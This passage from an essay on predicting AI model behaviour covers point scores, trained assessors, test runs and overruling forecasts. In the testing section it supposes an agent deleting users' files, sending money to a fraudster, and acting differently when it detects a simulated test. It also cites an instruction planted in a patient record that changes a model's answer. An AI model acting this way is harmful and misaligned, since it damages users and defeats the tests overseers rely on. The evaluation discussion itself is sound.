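3. Add up the points.
4. Run the target model on a few dozen cases, drop or reverse any cue that clearly points the wrong way, and choose a cut-off.
5. Test the result on cases that played no part in step 4, and compare it with always guessing the most common answer.

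For the heart model, the list could have eight cues that should favor a YES: being over 60, being male, chest pain typical of heart disease, heart pain during exercise, high blood pressure, high cholesterol, high blood sugar and an abnormal resting heart trace. Suppose a predictor uses 40 patients to choose a cut-off of 3 points, then tests it on 60 others, with these invented results.

| Points | Patients | Model answered YES |
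|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 14 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 or more | 8 | 8 |

The score is right for 26 of the 30 patients below the cut-off and 24 of the 30 others, or 83 percent overall. Always guessing NO would be right for 53 percent. With 60 patients, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the score clearly beats always guessing NO, but its true accuracy might be only 74 percent.

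The man in his forties gets 1 point, for being male. In his sixties he would get 2, which raises the estimated chance of a YES from 1 in 14 to 3 in 16 but leaves the prediction at NO. In the illustration by Mayne and colleagues, changing only his age changed the model's answer, so the prediction would have been wrong. One such error is no reason to abandon the score, because it put the chance of a YES at almost one in five. If the score wrongly predicted NO for many older patients, the predictor could give age 2 points and test the revised score on new cases.

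The directions in step 1 have to be right for the model, whatever is true in medicine.

### A formula fitted to the predictor

Judgmental bootstrapping needs only a long record of one person's predictions, not answers from the target model. Nobody appears to have tried it on people's predictions of AI behavior. Vafa and colleagues probably came closest. They trained a program to imitate how people revise their expectations of a language model, but used it to score models against those expectations rather than to improve people's forecasts.

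Bootstrapping removes a person's inconsistency but keeps any wrong weights, so it makes sense mainly when the model's answers are unavailable. Even then, a predictor who can name the cues and their directions can use equal weights without first making more than a hundred predictions. Bootstrapping would be most useful for someone who has already made many predictions but can't say how they made them.

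### Programs trained on the target model's record

An *assessor* is a program that learns from a target model's past results to predict whether that model will answer a new question correctly. The program that predicted the photograph model's failures in 2018 was an early example.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built assessors for 15 language models, including GPT-4o and o1, to estimate each model's chance of answering a question correctly. They collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, or standard tests. A language model rated each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and how unusual the question was. The assessors based their estimates on these 18 ratings and a nineteenth number for how hard the answer was to guess.

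The table gives their average scores for distinguishing questions a model would get right from those it would get wrong. A score of .5 is no better than guessing. The averages give more weight to the more accurate target models. "New" tasks and benchmarks are ones the assessor had not seen in training.

| What the assessor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 ratings, combined by decision trees | .839 | .810 | .747 |
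| 19 ratings, combined in a weighted sum | .801 | .781 | .710 |
| The question's text, read by a trained language model | .840 | .788 | .692 |
| The question's text, reduced to average word meanings | .805 | .740 | .480 |

The language model that read the full text did as well as the ratings on familiar tasks but lost more accuracy on new benchmarks. The assessor based on word meanings fell slightly below chance on the new benchmarks, so the patterns it had learned did not carry over. The decision trees also gave realistic probabilities, with a typical calibration error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

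Forecasts based only on a model's average accuracy are the same for every question, so they would score .5, which is an easy baseline to beat. The study compared assessors with other programs, not people, so it doesn't show how much assessors would improve on a person's forecasts.

With only six ratings, the decision trees did nearly as well as with the full set, scoring .811 on familiar tasks and .742 on new benchmarks. These scores are somewhat inflated because Zhou and colleagues picked the six after seeing which ratings had mattered most. Three ratings that had little to do with any particular skill (how unusual, how long and how guessable a question was) scored .742 on familiar tasks by themselves, which is a reason for caution about benchmarks.

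In the supplement to the version published in *Nature*, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also tried a formula with equal weights and no training. A model's ability $a_i$ on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The formula compares each ability with the question's demand $d_i$, and averages the results together with the question's guessability $g$, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$S = \frac{1}{19}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{18}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i-d_i)}} + g\right].$$

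An ability of 4 contributes .88 when the demand is 2 and .27 when it is 5. This formula scored .741, close to the trained decision trees' score on new benchmarks. The comparison gives the formula an advantage, because the researchers apparently estimated the abilities from the same questions they used to test it. Its probabilities were also much less realistic than the trees', typically off by 14 percentage points. The result still supports Dawes's view that most of the work in making predictions is choosing the cues and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

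Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, predicted with similar accuracy how 41 models would do on mathematics questions. They labeled each question with the abilities it required, from a list of 35, and estimated each model's strength in each ability. The average score was above .81 on new questions from the same benchmark and between .77 and .81 on a different one, although the abstract gives an upper figure of .86. The method treated all new questions as equally difficult, so these scores came entirely from matching each question's required abilities with the model's strengths.

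How hard people find a problem is an obvious but sometimes poor cue to whether a model will solve it. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, recorded before it began to answer. On problems from a school mathematics competition, these classifiers predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the problems' difficulty for students did. The longer the model reasoned, the less closely the classifiers' estimates of difficulty for the model matched difficulty for students.

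More reasoning also made the model harder to predict. Across several sets of mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, while the classifiers' score fell from .78 to .64. A more flexible classifier still reached .76 at the highest setting, so the information needed for prediction was still there. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern on new benchmarks, where prediction scores fell from .882 to .826 for GPT-4o and from .853 to .710 for o1, which reasons at length before it answers.

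An assessor needs hundreds or thousands of graded results, and new ones whenever the developer changes the model. It also predicts only whether the model will succeed. Someone who knows the right answer to a yes-or-no question can use that prediction to work out what the model will say, but they can't use it to work out which mistake the model will make on an open question. The same method can predict other outcomes, such as refusals, if someone records them.

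### Running the target model

Anyone who has the target model and the exact new input can usually run the model instead of predicting its behavior. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes success in their test of no use in itself. Trying out edits is also cheap. In their study, an AI investigator ran 5 to 15 experiments on each unexpected behavior, at a total cost of about $1 to $2.

A single test run can mislead if the model's answers vary. Suppose a model answers YES to a question 70 percent of the time. One run will match the next answer 58 percent of the time (.7² + .3² = .58), while always predicting YES would be right 70 percent of the time. Predicting the majority answer from five runs would be right about 63 percent of the time, and using many runs would bring accuracy close to 70 percent.

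Detecting rare behavior takes far more runs. If an AI agent deletes a user's files in one task out of 1,000, a tester who runs 100 tasks has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it happen. Even if 3,000 tasks pass without a deletion, the tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This assumes the test tasks resemble real ones.

Some tests can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. An agent tested with access to a company's real account, for example, might send the money to a fraudster. A simulated account is safer, but the agent may behave differently if it can tell that the account isn't real. More runs won't correct this, because they all use the simulated account. Testers can make the simulation more realistic or compare its results with records of ordinary use, but some doubt will remain.

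Test runs also can't cover an input that nobody has thought of. In the study where renaming "max" and "min" removed Gemma-3-27B's programming error, the renaming was tested only after a language model suggested that the names might be the cause. People therefore aren't the only source of such ideas. But they can still propose causes that an AI investigator misses, and they have to decide which behaviors matter enough to look for. An explanation that suggests a cause worth testing can be useful even if it doesn't improve anyone's predictions.

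### How people use a formula's forecast

A good formula helps only if people use it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast how well business students would do, and let them choose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a formula's. People who had seen the formula make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than a person. They lost confidence in the formula more quickly than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

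The same researchers found a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). People were much more willing to use an imperfect formula if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the permitted adjustments hardly mattered. Those who could make small adjustments also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the formula.

Giving someone a formula and leaving the final decision to them often loses some of the formula's accuracy. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to improve on the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. Few of the tasks resembled predicting another AI system, but the result suggests that a person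 who predicts less accurately than an assessor should usually accept the assessor's forecast.

### When to overrule a formula

The more probable a formula's forecast, the stronger the evidence a predictor needs to override it. Suppose a well-calibrated formula gives a 90 percent chance that the heart model will answer NO. The odds are 9 to 1, so a predictor should switch to YES only if they know a fact that, among cases with that forecast, is more than nine times as common when the answer is YES as when it is NO. If the formula gives only a 70 percent chance, the fact needs to be more than about 2.3 times as common.

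Few impressions are that informative. A defensible rule would let a predictor reverse a forecast only under these conditions:

- The decisive fact is not already among the formula's cues.
- Another person can check that it is true.
- Test runs or past cases show that such a fact nearly always changes the answer.
- The predictor writes down the reason and both forecasts before seeing the answer.

If a patient's description ends with an instruction to answer YES, that instruction is the AI equivalent of a broken leg and could meet all four conditions. A feeling that the model's explanation sounds hesitant would fail the third condition unless someone had checked how often hesitant explanations are followed by a changed answer.

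Written records make the rule easy to enforce. Whenever a predictor reverses a formula's yes-or-no forecast, either the predictor or the formula is right. A predictor who is right in 15 of 20 reversals probably has real knowledge, since coin tosses would do that well only about 2 percent of the time. If the predictor is right in only 8, the formula was right in the other 12, and the predictor should stop reversing its forecasts.

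Small changes to a probability need less policing. If an event happens with probability $q$ and the forecast is $f$, the expected Brier score is

$$(f-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Moving a correct forecast of 80 percent up to 85 adds only .05², or .0025, to the expected squared error, while moving it down to 30 adds .25. An organization could let people adjust a formula's forecasts by up to 5 percentage points, which would make them more willing to use it, and require written evidence for larger adjustments.

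If the developer has replaced the target model, forecasters should test the formula again on answers from the new version rather than overrule its individual forecasts.

### Aids and tests of understanding

An aid that improves predictions can invalidate a test of whether people learned anything from an explanation. Predictors who can run the target model will all score well, whatever explanation they read. Those given an assessor's forecast may copy it, and the explanation will then seem to add nothing.

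A researcher can still use an aid, such as a formula, as a baseline. If people given both the explanation and the formula predict better than the formula alone, they have contributed something the formula lacks. Comparing them with people given only the formula would show whether the explanation accounts for the improvement.

The points method could become a better test of what people have learned. Before and after reading explanations, people could list, without any help, the cues they think matter and the direction of each one's effect. The researcher would add up the cues with equal weights and see how well each list predicts the target model's answers. An improvement would show that the explanations had taught people which cues affect the model's answers, even if they still couldn't combine them in their heads.
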